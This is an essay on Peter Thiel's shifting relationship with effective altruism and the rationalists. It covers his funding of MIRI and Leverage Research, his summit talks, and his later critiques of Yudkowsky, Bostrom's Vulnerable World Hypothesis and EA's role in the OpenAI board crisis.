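# Peter Thiel and effective altruism: from 2013 summit speaker to critic

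## Thiel's early support and his talk at the 2013 summit

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, spoke at the movement's first summit in 2013 and had given money to two of the participating organisations. By 2024 he was saying that the Antichrist would present himself as an effective altruist.

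The movement took shape between about 2009 and 2012. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, one of its roots was moral philosophy, especially Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who can relieve extreme suffering with little sacrifice has a duty to do it. Another was charity evaluation. In 2007, some people from the finance industry who had found little good data on what charities achieve set up GiveWell to do the research full time. In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial share of their income. Ord had calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so an academic living modestly could pay for about 42,000 cures over a career. The name dates from 2011, when 17 members voted to call an umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism".

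The rationalists are a separate community that has overlapped with EA from the start. They gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many cared most about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), especially from advanced AI.

Thiel earned degrees in philosophy and law from Stanford, co-founded PayPal in 1998, sold it to eBay for $1.5 billion in 2002 and co-founded Palantir in 2004, according to the host who introduced his Independent Institute talk, *Developing the Developed World* (2015). In 2004 he also paid the 20-year-old Mark Zuckerberg $500,000 for 10.2% of Facebook, a stake that had brought him more than $1 billion in cash by the time Fortune published *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014). He gives to charity largely through the Thiel Foundation.

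Two organisations connected Thiel with effective altruists, and neither worked mainly on poverty. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The other was Leverage Research, which the philosopher Geoff Anders started in 2011. Its staff lived and worked together and could take on nearly any project that might improve the world. Almost all of them also spent hours examining their own minds with techniques Anders had devised.

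### What he gave, and when

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on April 30, 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter that gave $1,627,000. Every other past supporter gave less than a quarter of that. The foundation's total is within $5,000 of the lifetime total from Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype.

The list has no dates, and the sources for them are weaker. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, dates the start of Thiel's funding to 2005. The next year he, the institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity site Live Forever Club, lists $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. If the foundation's total includes both gifts, about $1.3 million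 of it remains undated.

Although these dates are rough, they are enough to show that Thiel funded an AI institute before the effective altruism movement grew up around it. In 2005, effective altruism had no name and hardly any organisations.

The institute also had a different aim in 2005 than it did in later years as MIRI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Thiel's first gifts therefore went to people who meant to build such an AI. He shared a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where, according to The New Atlantis, he said that once he had found out about the Singularity (roughly, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence), it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

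There is no comparable list for Leverage. Lydia Laurenson's 2026 history, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, reports that Anders won $100,000 from Tallinn after a pitch at a Singularity Summit, and then "further hundreds of thousands" from Thiel. Thiel and every other Leverage funder she approached declined to comment. Professional fact-checkers reviewed her article. Oliver Habryka, a former Leverage intern, thought it mediocre and wrong in its emphasis but judged almost all of it literally true, in comments reproduced in the EA Forum post *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*. The order of magnitude is therefore probably right, but nobody has published an exact sum.

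### Globalization and technology

Thiel had been making the argument of his summit talk to donors for some years. In late 2010 his foundation held an evening for eight unusual non-profits, including the Singularity Institute, and gave each four minutes to make its case. A guest from a technology charity described the event the next day in Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy*. In his closing remarks, Thiel distinguished "extensive" change, which means doing more of something that works, from "intensive" change, which means producing something new. He said that going from zero to one is much harder than going from one to many. A donor who wants intensive change has to back many ideas that look weird, in the hope that one or two succeed.

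The guest left with the impression that Thiel thought the world needed both sorts of giving, though years later Thiel was advising against large-scale philanthropy. The guest also thought that only one of the eight pitches, the Singularity Institute's, had failed completely.

Thiel makes the argument most fully in his 2015 talk. He starts by distinguishing "globalization" from "technology", which people tend to use as synonyms. He uses "globalization" to mean copying things that work, such as going from one typewriter to 100, and draws it on a horizontal axis. He uses "technology" to mean doing new things, such as going from a typewriter to a word processor, and draws it on the vertical axis.

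He then applies this scheme to the last two centuries. From 1815 to 1914 the world had a great deal of both globalization and technological progress. The First World War reversed globalization, as trade broke down and part of the world turned communist, while technology kept advancing. Globalization picked up again around 1971, with Henry Kissinger's trip to China, but the meaning of "technology" then narrowed. In the 1950s and 1960s the word had covered nuclear power, new medicines, space travel, supersonic aircraft and the green revolution in farming, and it has since come to mean computers. His stagnation thesis is that since about 1970 technology has advanced quickly in the world of "bits" and slowly almost everywhere else, in the world of "atoms". His political explanation is that regulation stifled progress in atoms and left bits mostly alone. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a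 LessWrong post from 2024, names him and the economist Tyler Cowen as leading proponents of the idea.

The evidence in Thiel's talk is weak. His list of what technology used to mean mixes achievements, such as the green revolution, with things that never arrived, such as underwater cities and flying cars, so he is partly comparing old hopes with present results. He also challenges his audience to name one Hollywood science fiction film from the previous 25 years that shows technology in a good light. A lack of such films may reflect the culture, but it is little evidence of how fast batteries or drugs improved. One can accept his distinction between copying and inventing and still doubt the history he attaches to it.

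Thiel then turns to vocabulary. In the 1950s people spoke of a first world and a third world, and the first world was distinguished by accelerating technology. Now they speak of developed and developing countries. The newer terms imply that poor countries are catching up with rich ones, which is a theory of globalization, and that rich countries are finished. Thiel wants his listeners to reject the second idea. Northwestern Engineering's *PayPal Cofounder Encourages Students to Seek Secrets, Build Monopolies* (2014) reports the same complaint from a talk in December 2014, that calling a country "developed" amounts to announcing the end of progress there. He therefore likes to finish by asking how to develop the developed world.

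Thiel says that both globalization and new technology must advance for the 21st century to succeed. He doubts that globalization can continue alone. In his book *Zero to One* (2014), he argues that if billions of people in China and India come to live as Americans do with only today's tools, the pollution will be ruinous. On this view, the poor can catch up only with new technology.

### Seven days in the Bay Area

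Leverage Research ran the first Effective Altruism Summit, a seven-day event, in 2013. According to Laurenson, it took place in the large Oakland house where Leverage's staff lived. According to the EA Forum history, staff attended from MIRI, GiveWell, Giving What We Can, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, and The Life You Can Save, a charity built on Singer's ideas. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, also attended, as did an animal-welfare group and The High Impact Network, a Leverage project for building the movement.

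Thiel was one of four keynote speakers, along with Tallinn, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Singer, who joined by video. Critics of the movement have sometimes called Thiel "the" keynote speaker at an EA conference, which is wrong for 2013. He did, however, fund both the host and one of the guests.

Thiel spoke on the evening of the second day, after a session of rationality training. Holly Morgan, a former executive director of The Life You Can Save who had helped start the movement as a student in Oxford, blogged about the summit during the week. Her post, *Effective Altruism Summit*, describes his theory that the world now needs technological progress more than globalization, because inventing useful technologies will bring more value than replicating existing ones. She adds that he talked a lot about moving "from 0 to 1" rather than "from 1 to many".

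Thiel was giving much the same speech elsewhere. He gave a talk called "Developing the Developed World" at a Munich conference early that year, according to 33rd Square's *Peter Thiel on Development In The Future* (2013), and was still using the title in 2015. The summit audience seems to have heard his standard case, not one designed for people who give money to the poor. A question about how to develop the developed world must have sounded at least a little perverse to them.

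Morgan asked Thiel why technological progress is good at all. She thought it probably was, but she could see how it might not be. Her example was factory farming, where technology has caused an unprecedented number of animals to suffer. Thiel replied that moving resources from globalization to technology would be good for everyone, including the developing world.

As Morgan reports it, Thiel's answer does not address her question. She had asked whether technology makes the world better once everybody it affects is counted, including animals. He told her that it is better than the alternative for people, including poor people. His view is understandable, since a poor country can only copy what somebody has already invented, and the green revolution is one of his own examples. But the argument works only if the next invention is more like a better strain of wheat than like a battery cage. Her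 account is a few lines long and she wrote it on three hours' sleep, so he may well have said more.

### How far he agreed with them

Some of the sympathy was real and can be inferred from what Thiel was saying in those years. In the 2015 talk, he complains that "social" entrepreneurs blur two meanings of the word, good for society and seen as good by society, and he thinks most of them end up chasing approval. A similar complaint led to the founding of GiveWell. He also admires companies with a mission, meaning those working on an important problem that nobody else would solve. Effective altruists reason in much the same way when they look for neglected problems. Both Thiel and the people at MIRI also took seriously ideas that most donors found embarrassing.

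Thiel did not share the movement's main cause, global health and development, which was all GiveWell funded before 2014. Ord's £24 cure for blindness is a nearly pure case of "one to many", because the cure already exists and donations pay to provide it to more people. On Thiel's diagram, that is progress along the horizontal axis. Many people in his audience had pledged part of their income to this sort of work, and he was telling them that they would do more good on the vertical axis.

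The disagreement is also about method. GiveWell's kind of giving relies on randomised trials, in which researchers give a treatment to some people or villages and not to others. Thiel told his audience in 2015 that science starts with the number two, with experiments one can repeat, whereas every moment in the history of technology happens only once. If he is right, an approach that waits for trial evidence will never pick out the inventions he cares about. The obvious objection is that a donor without evidence cannot tell an invention from an expensive mistake, and that Thiel, who expects most of his weird bets to fail, can afford mistakes more easily than a malaria charity can.

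Thiel's views partly overlapped with the movement's, though. The first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, had 813 respondents who counted themselves as members, and they could choose several causes. According to the EA Forum history, 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. MIRI came fourth among the charities they gave to. A 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped shape the thinking of the second group. It argued that delay in developing technology could prevent an astronomical number of happy lives from ever existing, and Thiel could have agreed with that. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, since extinction would forfeit everything, and Thiel's later quarrel with the movement began over this point.

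In 2013 Thiel was on friendly terms with the part of EA that thought about AI and the far future, and he was asking the rest to change its priorities. Nobody seems to have taken offence. Morgan passed his answer on to her readers and asked what they thought.

### The 2014 summit, and Leverage afterwards

Leverage ran a second summit on August 2 and 3, 2014, after a smaller retreat that took up the week before. Thiel spoke again. In May 2022, the forum user DPiepgrass (2022) asked in *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* about the basis for the quoted phrase, which came from an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres. A user called Ruby replied only that Thiel gave a talk in 2014, while Evan Gaensbauer replied that Thiel was the sole keynote speaker that year.

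Gaensbauer is the only source for the stronger claim that Thiel was the sole keynote speaker, and he was writing almost eight years after the event. The organisers' announcement on LessWrong, *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), names no speakers. It seems safe to say that Thiel spoke in 2014. He may have been the only keynote speaker, in which case Torres's phrase would fit 2014 well enough, but it would take a programme or a recording to confirm this.

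In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism took over the conference and renamed it EA Global. Gaensbauer says that Thiel himself broke off his direct ties with the movement around the same time. His interest in AI had drawn him to the movement, but by around 2015 he had stopped giving to MIRI, whose pessimism about AI he no longer shared.

Thiel continued to fund Leverage. In 2017 Anders pitched him a for-profit offshoot called Paradigm Academy and, according to Laurenson, promised to find or train ten "masters" of a discipline within three years. Most of Leverage's staff left in a restructuring in 2019, and by 2021 it had four people. Writing for the organisation in *Updates from Leverage Research*, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2021) says that it had become much less engaged with both EA and the rationalists and intended to stay that way. In June 2021 Leverage helped organise a workshop in Denver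 on bottlenecks in science and technology, where Thiel gave a keynote. Gaensbauer, citing Anders, says Thiel was still a major donor in 2021 or 2022. This is second-hand, but the Denver talk makes it plausible. By then the group's main research programme was a history of how scientific fields get started, starting with electricity.

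## The break with MIRI, and the critique made before FTX collapsed

Thiel's earliest known explanation of his break with MIRI came in a 2022 speech, about seven years after the break. He said people at the Singularity Institute used to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the board, would be the most important technology in history, and that somebody had better make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on it and had become more pessimistic about where it would lead. He said the group had "devolved" into a sort of camp at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. In his account, it had gone in 15 years from "transhumanist", wanting technology to carry people beyond their natural limits, to "Luddite", a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines.

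This criticism is partly right. The institute set out to build a friendly AI and ended up wanting to stop others from building a dangerous one. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy, and that it hoped governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Thiel called them Luddites in 2022, before that change of priority, so the label was a fairly good prediction, though a rude one.

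Thiel's date is less certain. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, reportedly thought in 2014 that there was only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but his pessimism later returned. So at least one of the institute's leaders was probably less pessimistic in 2015 than the year before. Thiel may have been reacting to other people at MIRI, or he may have attributed several years of gradual change to a single year.

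No known statement by Thiel from 2015 to 2021 describes the break. The best support is Evan Gaensbauer's account of why the donations to MIRI stopped. He wrote it some months before the 2022 speech, so he could not have based it on the speech.

### A different complaint about AI

Thiel did talk about AI in those years, and he worried about centralized power. Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* transcribes his 2019 talk at COSM, a technology conference. He said that in 1969 everyone expected computers to put a few large companies and governments in control of everything. He illustrated that fear with a *Star Trek* episode about a planet run by a computer, where everybody is peaceful and docile and nothing ever happens. By 1999, in his account, the consensus had swung to a libertarian, almost anarchic internet, and by 2019 it had swung all the way back. "If crypto is libertarian, then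 AI is communist", he argued, because AI is centralized and the computer knows more about you than you do. He added that communist China loves AI and dislikes cryptocurrency, and he thought Silicon Valley was far too fond of AI.

Thiel showed the same preoccupation in *Make Ticker Tape Parades Great Again*, a December 2021 Hoover Institution interview in which he talked about "totalitarian conformism" and the promise of cryptocurrency.

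Thiel thought Silicon Valley was too enamoured of AI, but he later criticized MIRI for its lack of zeal. These positions are consistent if he mainly fears concentrated power and thinks that stopping AI would require even more of it than building AI does. He had already reasoned this way about the big technology companies. When the host at COSM asked about the campaign against them, Thiel disclosed that he sat on Facebook's board and said that the most likely alternative to Silicon Valley was Chinese companies under Communist Party control, which would be even more centralized. He did not connect this argument with MIRI in 2019. In the COSM talk, he mentioned killer robots only as a Hollywood story, one of several ways of exaggerating how fast technology was moving.

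### The speeches at Stanford and Oxford

The recording in which Thiel tells the MIRI story is almost certainly of his talk at Stanford's Academic Freedom Conference on November 4, 2022. In it he refers to a post from "April of this year" that came out in April 2022. Much of the wording recurs in a speech he gave in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, the student debating society. *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, a hostile review, calls that speech a confusing remake of the one from the Stanford conference. The conference programme (2022) lists Thiel's talk on November 4 under the title "The End of the Future".

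In both speeches he tried to explain the stagnation he had complained about for years. WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, a sympathetic account of the Oxford version, sets out the argument. Defenders of the universities answer complaints about the humanities by pointing to science. Thiel replies that science has stalled too, outside computing. The defenders then say that this may be for the best, since science and technology have become so dangerous. To show that people really held this last view, he cited a blog post by Yudkowsky and a paper by Nick Bostrom. He ended by warning that people should fear a tyranny promising "peace and safety" more than they fear the apocalypse, an argument he later developed at length.

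### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published the post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on April 1, 2022. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make a very capable AI pursue what people actually want), or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was unattainable, people should work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Thiel quoted this at Stanford and again at Oxford, where he said it finally confirmed his suspicion, according to the transcript in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). At Stanford he added that these people had apparently woken up one day and decided the best thing left was to hand out Kool-Aid, as at the People's Temple, the sect whose members died in a mass murder-suicide at Jonestown in 1978.

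Thiel was right about Yudkowsky's mood but wrong about his advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises Yudkowsky's recommendation as maximising the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it does not, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is then worth about as much as going from 1 in 4 to 2 in 5. This gives people a reason to keep working even when the position looks nearly hopeless, which is very different from the spirit of Jonestown. The reply still criticises the phrase "die with dignity" as depressing and likely to sap people's motivation, so Thiel was not the only one to dislike it.

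The title was also partly an April Fool's joke, as a colleague explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The colleague wrote that MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a strategy or given up on reducing the risk, though the despair in the post was sincere. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance of AI going disastrously wrong at between 66% and 98%, so an outsider who concluded that MIRI expected the worst was mostly right.

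It is less clear whether Thiel thinks the danger is real. At Stanford he allowed that it might lie deep in the logic of the whole AI project. He suggested that if you believe in Darwin or Machiavelli, you expect every actor to look after itself, so you could never know that a superhuman AI was aligned with you. He called this a very deep problem that people had avoided for 20 years, then went straight on to talk about the Kool-Aid. But this is close to what Yudkowsky believes, and Thiel did not explain how someone could accept it without being gloomy.

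### Bostrom's paper and Thiel's reading of it

Thiel was ruder about Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People like Bostrom were interesting, he said at Stanford, because they had nothing to say: they were like the Mouth of Sauron, the Dark Lord's herald in Tolkien, and so revealed exactly where the zeitgeist was. He then read out Bostrom's "four-part program" for stabilizing the world:

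1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that no large population of actors exists with a wide and recognizably human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

The list is genuine, and Thiel read it almost word for word at Stanford. It comes from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physics happens not to allow that, but nobody knew this beforehand, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

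Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global body can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

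Bostrom lists the four measures as possibilities that one can "theoretically" consider, then discards two of them. He calls a general halt to research "a non-starter" and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, a line Thiel could have quoted in his own support. He estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a single user is enough for some weapons.

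Thiel has more of a case on policing and global governance. Bostrom explicitly declines to judge whether the world should want them, all things considered, but he thinks they are the only general protection and that his argument counts in their favour. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Thiel joked that the scheme would fail if even one little island stayed outside it. Bostrom similarly says that if one person could use a germ to kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery to prevent it.

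So "program" is the wrong word for a conditional analysis, though a reader who finds the paper unsettling has not misread it. Three years before Thiel's critique, a writer for The Next Web (2019) called the same four measures terrifying and described the last as a one-world government, but added that Bostrom was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct. Thiel left out that caveat. His claim that Bostrom speaks for the zeitgeist is even weaker, because Bostrom remarks that his argument for more surveillance and global governance seems to have played no significant role in recent debates on either.

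### The rationalists' objections, and a better case for Thiel

Rationalists who discussed the speeches online objected mainly that Thiel had given no argument about AI risk and had mentioned none of other people's. This is largely true, apart from the aside about Darwin and Machiavelli. One of them complained that he had "grossly misquoted" Bostrom, though "misrepresented" would be fairer, at least for the Stanford speech. A more charitable listener thought Thiel was talking about culture, and meant that people who worry about AI think they are guided by technical considerations when they really share a general habit of smothering new technology. He may well have meant that, and it would explain why he criticized attitudes, but showing that people habitually fear new technology would not show whether a particular machine is safe.

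Another objection was that Thiel had accepted Bostrom's dilemma, a choice between a technology that may kill everyone and a state that watches everyone. Thiel prefers to risk the technology, but he did not show that it is less dangerous than Bostrom thinks.

A better argument for Thiel's side than the one he made is that a global state strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would be a single point of failure. Bostrom concedes this, saying that political progress might end for good if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government. Nothing in his scheme would keep such a government devoted to reducing risk, and its rulers could benefit from a disaster that harmed most of their subjects. The government could even increase the danger it was set up to remove, because its rulers would have good reason to look for black balls themselves, since the most destructive weapons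 would best keep them in power.

Bostrom responds by suggesting surveillance systems that operate only when several independent parties consent, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He also warns that a black ball might leave only days or hours to respond, which would be too late to start building such a system. His reply is serious, but he is asking people to accept a definite and perhaps permanent danger as insurance against one that may never arise, and nobody has a good estimate of either. On the evidence of this paper, Thiel's fear is reasonable, but his confidence about which danger is greater is harder to justify.

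The dilemma may also be less stark than either man makes it sound. In *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), a Vox article replying to the Oxford speech, Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, argued for speeding up safe and defensive technologies relative to harmful ones. He gave vaccines and low-carbon concrete and steel as examples, and also wanted ordinary regulation, such as safety tests for high-risk AI and stricter rules for biological laboratories. Bostrom recommends much the same in his paper as a first step, though he thinks it would cover only some of the dangers. Belfield spent part of the article on Thiel's 193-acre refuge in New Zealand, but that part doesn't address the worry about a global state.

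### The order of events

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Well before founding it, he had taken up "earning to give", the idea that one can do a lot of good by making a fortune and donating it. By 2022 he was effective altruism's most famous donor and one of its largest. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, as Neumeister reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

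Thiel spoke at Stanford on November 4, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He had fallen out with MIRI years earlier and had been complaining about centralized power since at least 2019. The collapse of FTX therefore cannot explain why he turned on MIRI and Bostrom.

FTX's collapse could still have sharpened Thiel's later criticism, but there is little sign of this in the speech he gave in January 2023. He was speaking in Oxford, where effective altruism got its name, two months after the movement's best-known donor had gone bankrupt. Published accounts of the speech describe him reading from Yudkowsky and Bostrom again and do not mention FTX. Nobody seems to have reported any public remark by Thiel about Bankman-Fried or the exchange, then or since, though he speaks so often that one may exist. He had recently been promoting cryptocurrency as the libertarian alternative to AI, which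 may have made a crypto fraud an awkward subject for him, but that is a guess.

The transcribed passages from the two speeches do not name effective altruism either. In them, Thiel criticised an Oxford philosopher and a rationalist research institute he had once funded. Even his admirers could mistake which group he meant. The account in WORLD attributes "death with dignity" to Singularity University, a different organisation. Belfield brought effective altruists into the argument by answering on their behalf.

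## Naming effective altruists: OpenAI, China and the AI debate, 2023 and 2024

Over dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023, Thiel warned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky "has programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Keach Hagey reported the remark in the Wall Street Journal, drawing on her book about Altman. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Altman dismissed the warning by pointing out that Elon Musk, who shared Yudkowsky's fears about AI, had left OpenAI in 2018.

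Thiel's quoted words are about Yudkowsky, a rationalist, and the people he had influenced. "That stuff" presumably meant Yudkowsky's belief that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The Decoder describes the warning as one about effective altruism, but that is a reporter's interpretation. Thiel may well have used the term over dinner, but it is not in the quoted sentence.

### The firing of Sam Altman

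On November 17, 2023, shortly after the dinner, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Some people immediately blamed effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, complained of the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" (Fortune, 2023).

Two of the four directors who removed Altman had ties to the movement, as people on the EA Forum noted at the time in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. They were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that follows effective altruist ideas. In 2021 she took over the board seat of her former manager there, Holden Karnofsky, who had been a keynote speaker alongside Thiel at the 2013 summit. The other two directors were OpenAI's chief scientist,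 Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. D'Angelo had never explicitly identified with effective altruism, according to *Tasha McCauley*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Sutskever, who gathered much of the evidence, had begun long before Thiel's dinner. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also written the board a 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, as he confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner also described a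 pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board. A summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 says the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him. The firm found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. The new board backed Altman and had reason to welcome the finding about safety. But Toner, who had voted to remove him, also said the decision was about trust and not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. This explanation is probably right, since people on both sides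 of the dispute gave it.

Safety still played a part. Hagey reports that Altman said an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified she had doubted whether OpenAI's board was really overseeing the company when the stakes were about to get much higher. A director who worries about dangerous AI has an extra reason to object when the chief executive misleads her, but a director with no interest in the subject could object too.

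In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi calls Thiel's warning paranoid, false and unrelated to the firing, except that he thinks such stories made Altman afraid of the safety-minded directors and led him to try to force Toner off the board. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave over an article Toner had written, though McCauley had not said this. Thezvi is guessing at Altman's motive, but if he is right, talk of an effective altruist takeover helped cause the crisis that seemed to confirm it.

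Thiel's figure of "half the people" also looks much too high. So many employees threatened to leave that the company reinstated Altman within days, and a workforce that Yudkowsky had "programmed" would hardly have supported him like this. Some of these employees may still have shared Yudkowsky's fears and backed Altman partly to protect their jobs. Even Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

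### The comparison with Calvinism

The earliest recording in which Thiel himself names effective altruists seems to be Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen before an audience in Miami on February 21, 2024. Cowen asked Thiel why he was not a Calvinist. Calvinism, a branch of Protestantism, includes the doctrine of total depravity, the belief that sin has damaged every human faculty, including reason. Thiel replied that if people are too depraved to think, there is no point in having a conversation. He then said that effective altruists and "East Bay" rationalists were much closer to Calvinism than they let on.

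He based this on a distinction from Thomas Aquinas. The intellect works out what is true and good, and the will chooses and acts. Someone who knows that smoking kills but lights another cigarette has a sound intellect and a weak will. Thiel said medieval thinkers trusted the intellect and thought the will was weak, and that modern people have roughly reversed this. He said rationalists claim to stand for the intellect, but among themselves they see it as all "spaghetti code" (a program too tangled to follow) and think they can never be right about anything, only "a little bit less wrong".

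Thiel is right that rationalists dwell on error, as the name LessWrong suggests. But looking for errors does not mean giving up on reason. Trying to become less wrong requires believing that people can catch some of their own mistakes, whereas Calvinists think fallen people cannot repair themselves without God's grace.

Rationalists also seem to trust argument a great deal. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* calls winning arguments the main way to change the world. A critic could more fairly accuse rationalists of trusting their reasoning too much, since a long chain of it has led some of them to conclude that governments should halt AI.

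Thiel also accused effective altruists of fatalism. When someone in Miami asked when humans would destroy themselves, he said that nothing was written in stone and that he was neither a Calvinist nor a "p(doom), EA East Bay rationalist". P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. But people who think a catastrophe is likely can still act to prevent it. Yudkowsky's advice to work to double tiny odds of success would make no sense if the outcome were fixed. Thiel has a better case about morale, because people who think they will almost certainly fail may stop trying.

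Thiel extended the complaint to Cowen, who expects the West to muddle through. He said this view also showed a distrust of human thought and choice, and compared it to an investor who has no idea what to back and so writes a cheque to everyone who asks. The analogy fits effective altruists badly, since they compare charities in order to be selective about which ones they fund.

Later that evening Thiel said that Bostrom and the communists were probably both "pretty optimistic about human nature". He had just accused much the same camp of thinking too little of people, but the two claims are mostly compatible if we distinguish intellect from will. Thiel trusts people to think but not with power, and he believes that Bostrom and the rationalists have this backwards.

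### Whose side is China on?

Cowen also asked what AI would do to the rivalry between the United States and China. Thiel said he had no answers, then gave a case for each side. China, he said, would not hesitate to train AI on its whole population. But the US was probably ahead, and a language model that cannot identify Winnie the Pooh (Chinese internet users have mocked Xi Jinping with the character) might be too crippled to work. He added that there was "an intuition" that effective altruists "simply are doing what the CCP wants", which was to stop large language models. His wording leaves it unclear whether he also thought some of them were deliberate saboteurs.

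The reasoning seems to be that language models favour the US, so the Chinese Communist Party must want them stopped, and effective altruists want them stopped too. Even if all of that were true, it would show only that the two groups want the same thing, perhaps for different reasons. Thiel's next remark also weakens the claim. He said that if AI helps the US much more than China, China may decide it is bound to lose in the long run and invade Taiwan in the next year or two. Americans would then also have reason to want slower AI progress, since it might make a war less likely.

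In August 2024 Thiel discussed China again, on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast. Rogan raised the usual objection to regulating AI, that China will develop it as fast as it can and America must keep up. Thiel offered what he thought was probably the best counterargument, that the Communist Party is fanatical about control and so might slow AI down in a way that Silicon Valley would not. He said he had seen this with China's internet companies, which probably strengthened the party's control but carried perhaps a 20% risk of weakening it. That risk may have been too much for the party, and functionaries pushed aside Jack Ma of Alibaba and others like him. Thiel added that he did not fully believe the argument.

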